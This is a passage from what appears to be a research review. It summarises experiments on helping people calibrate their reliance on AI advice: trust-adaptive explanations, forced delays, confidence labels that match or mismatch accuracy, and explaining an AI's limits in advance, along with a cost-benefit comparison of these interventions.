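### Matching the explanation to the reader's trust

All these forms of help treat every reader alike, but an argument against the AI's answer may help someone who trusts it too much and harm someone who already doubts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore varied the help according to the reader's trust. The study tested graduates answering school science questions and medical doctors diagnosing invented patients, all recruited online in the UK and US. Each condition had 30 graduates or 20 doctors.

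Each person worked through 30 cases. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. After each case, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted what people did next. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct ones, compared with 40% at other times.

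In the adaptive conditions, people whose last rating was 4 or lower saw an explanation supporting the AI's next answer. People whose last rating was 9 or 10 saw a counter-explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation.

The researchers added the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted. This total falls only if the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice widens, so it matches the test used here. Supporting explanations reduced the total by 9 to 38% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced it by 19 to 36% when trust was high. The 38% in the paper's abstract describes only moments of low trust. Showing the same explanations in every case worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

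In another experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. Adaptive explanations reduced how often people rejected right advice when their trust was low, from 65.1% to 44.4%, and how often they accepted wrong advice when their trust was high, from 56.4% to 42.4%. Across low-trust and high-trust moments combined, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points.

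These are among the most promising results for any form of help, but Srinivasan and Thomason compare moments of low or high trust, and the help itself can change who reaches those moments and how often. A few very distrustful people may also supply many of the low-trust cases. Random assignment therefore doesn't ensure that the moments compared are alike. More reassuringly, when the researchers combined both kinds of explanation, accuracy was also highest across all the cases where people and the AI had disagreed.

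An everyday assistant would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of doing this from the history of the interaction, such as using the AI's recent accuracy. The estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and were poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would be tiresome. The participants also learned straight away whether an answer was right, which most users don't.

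Slowing people down helped only when trust was high, in which case a 10-second pause before they could answer reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not make people judge its advice any better.

### Confidence labels that match, and labels that don't

Steyvers and colleagues had to re-sort old data to estimate what would happen if an AI's wording matched its chance of being right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues set in advance whether the AI's confidence labels would match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study solved only about 26%.

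The confidence label matched the answer in eight cases, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven cases it was the other way round, and the remaining five had medium confidence. In the last two rows of the table, a value of 1 means that people accepted and rejected the advice equally often.

| | Matched labels | Mismatched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
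| Odds of accepting wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of rejecting right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the labels were mismatched, but people who simply followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would produce the same results, because a mismatched label is always "high" on a wrong answer and "low" on a right one. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), whereas whether the label matched made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

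That habit makes accurate labels useful and inaccurate ones harmful. However, no one in the study used an AI whose labels were consistently reliable. Everyone saw matched and mismatched labels in almost equal numbers, so they had no reason to learn to trust them. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the 18-point difference may come from which puzzles were in each set.

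### Explaining the AI's limits in advance

A designer can also describe an AI's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura and colleagues tried this with 418 UK adults, who judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. One group saw no examples beforehand. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The last group saw both and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction greatly.

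Only this last group rated its trust in individual predictions reliably differently from the group without examples. The two groups' answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably once the researchers accounted for people's existing attitudes. The study can't show whether the warning would help people reject wrong predictions, because participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy but never had to accept or reject a diagnosis.

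The researchers also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, but only 6% of the variation in trust itself. Much of the 31% may come from differences in the AI's performance alone. If the AI performs better on one set than another and people trust it equally on both, the gap will differ even though nobody has noticed the difference in performance. People's trust also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, but they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

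### Comparing the benefits and the time they take

| Form of help | Wrong answers | Right answers | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking | Acceptance fell from 64% to 48% | Accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% | Up to 30 seconds a case for waiting |
| Reminder to verify | Accepted less on law-school questions | Accepted more on the same questions | One sentence to read |
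| Highlighted words or hidden answers | Accepted less on law-school questions | Accepted less, but not significantly | Hidden answers took significantly longer |
| Arguments for both answers | Accuracy rose | No clear loss | Two arguments to read |
| Suggested research questions | No change | People moved towards them less | Part of about 20 minutes' research |
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Any rise in acceptance was smaller than for right answers | Acceptance rose from 35% to 56% with a real model | 15 seconds |
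| Counter-explanation at high trust | Acceptance fell from 56% to 42% with a real model | Any fall in acceptance was smaller than for wrong answers | A short text to read |
| Matched confidence labels | Accepted less than with mismatched labels | Accepted more than with mismatched labels | Almost none |
| Limits explained in advance | Not measured | Not measured | A longer introduction |

Delays become less worthwhile as an AI improves, because people wait through more correct answers for each wrong one. Suppose a 30-second wait prevents people from accepting 16 in every 100 wrong answers, the average effect of the forcing designs. If the AI is right 75% of the time, people must wait on 400 answers to meet 100 wrong ones, or about 12 minutes for each acceptance prevented. If it is right 95% of the time, they must wait on 2,000 answers, or about an hour for each acceptance prevented.

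The AI in the earlier example was right on 90% of its high-confidence answers and 50% of its low-confidence ones, which made up half the total. Delaying only the low-confidence answers would halve the waiting compared with delaying every answer, and would still cover 25 of the 30 errors in every 100 answers. The other five would be high-confidence answers, which people are also most likely to accept.
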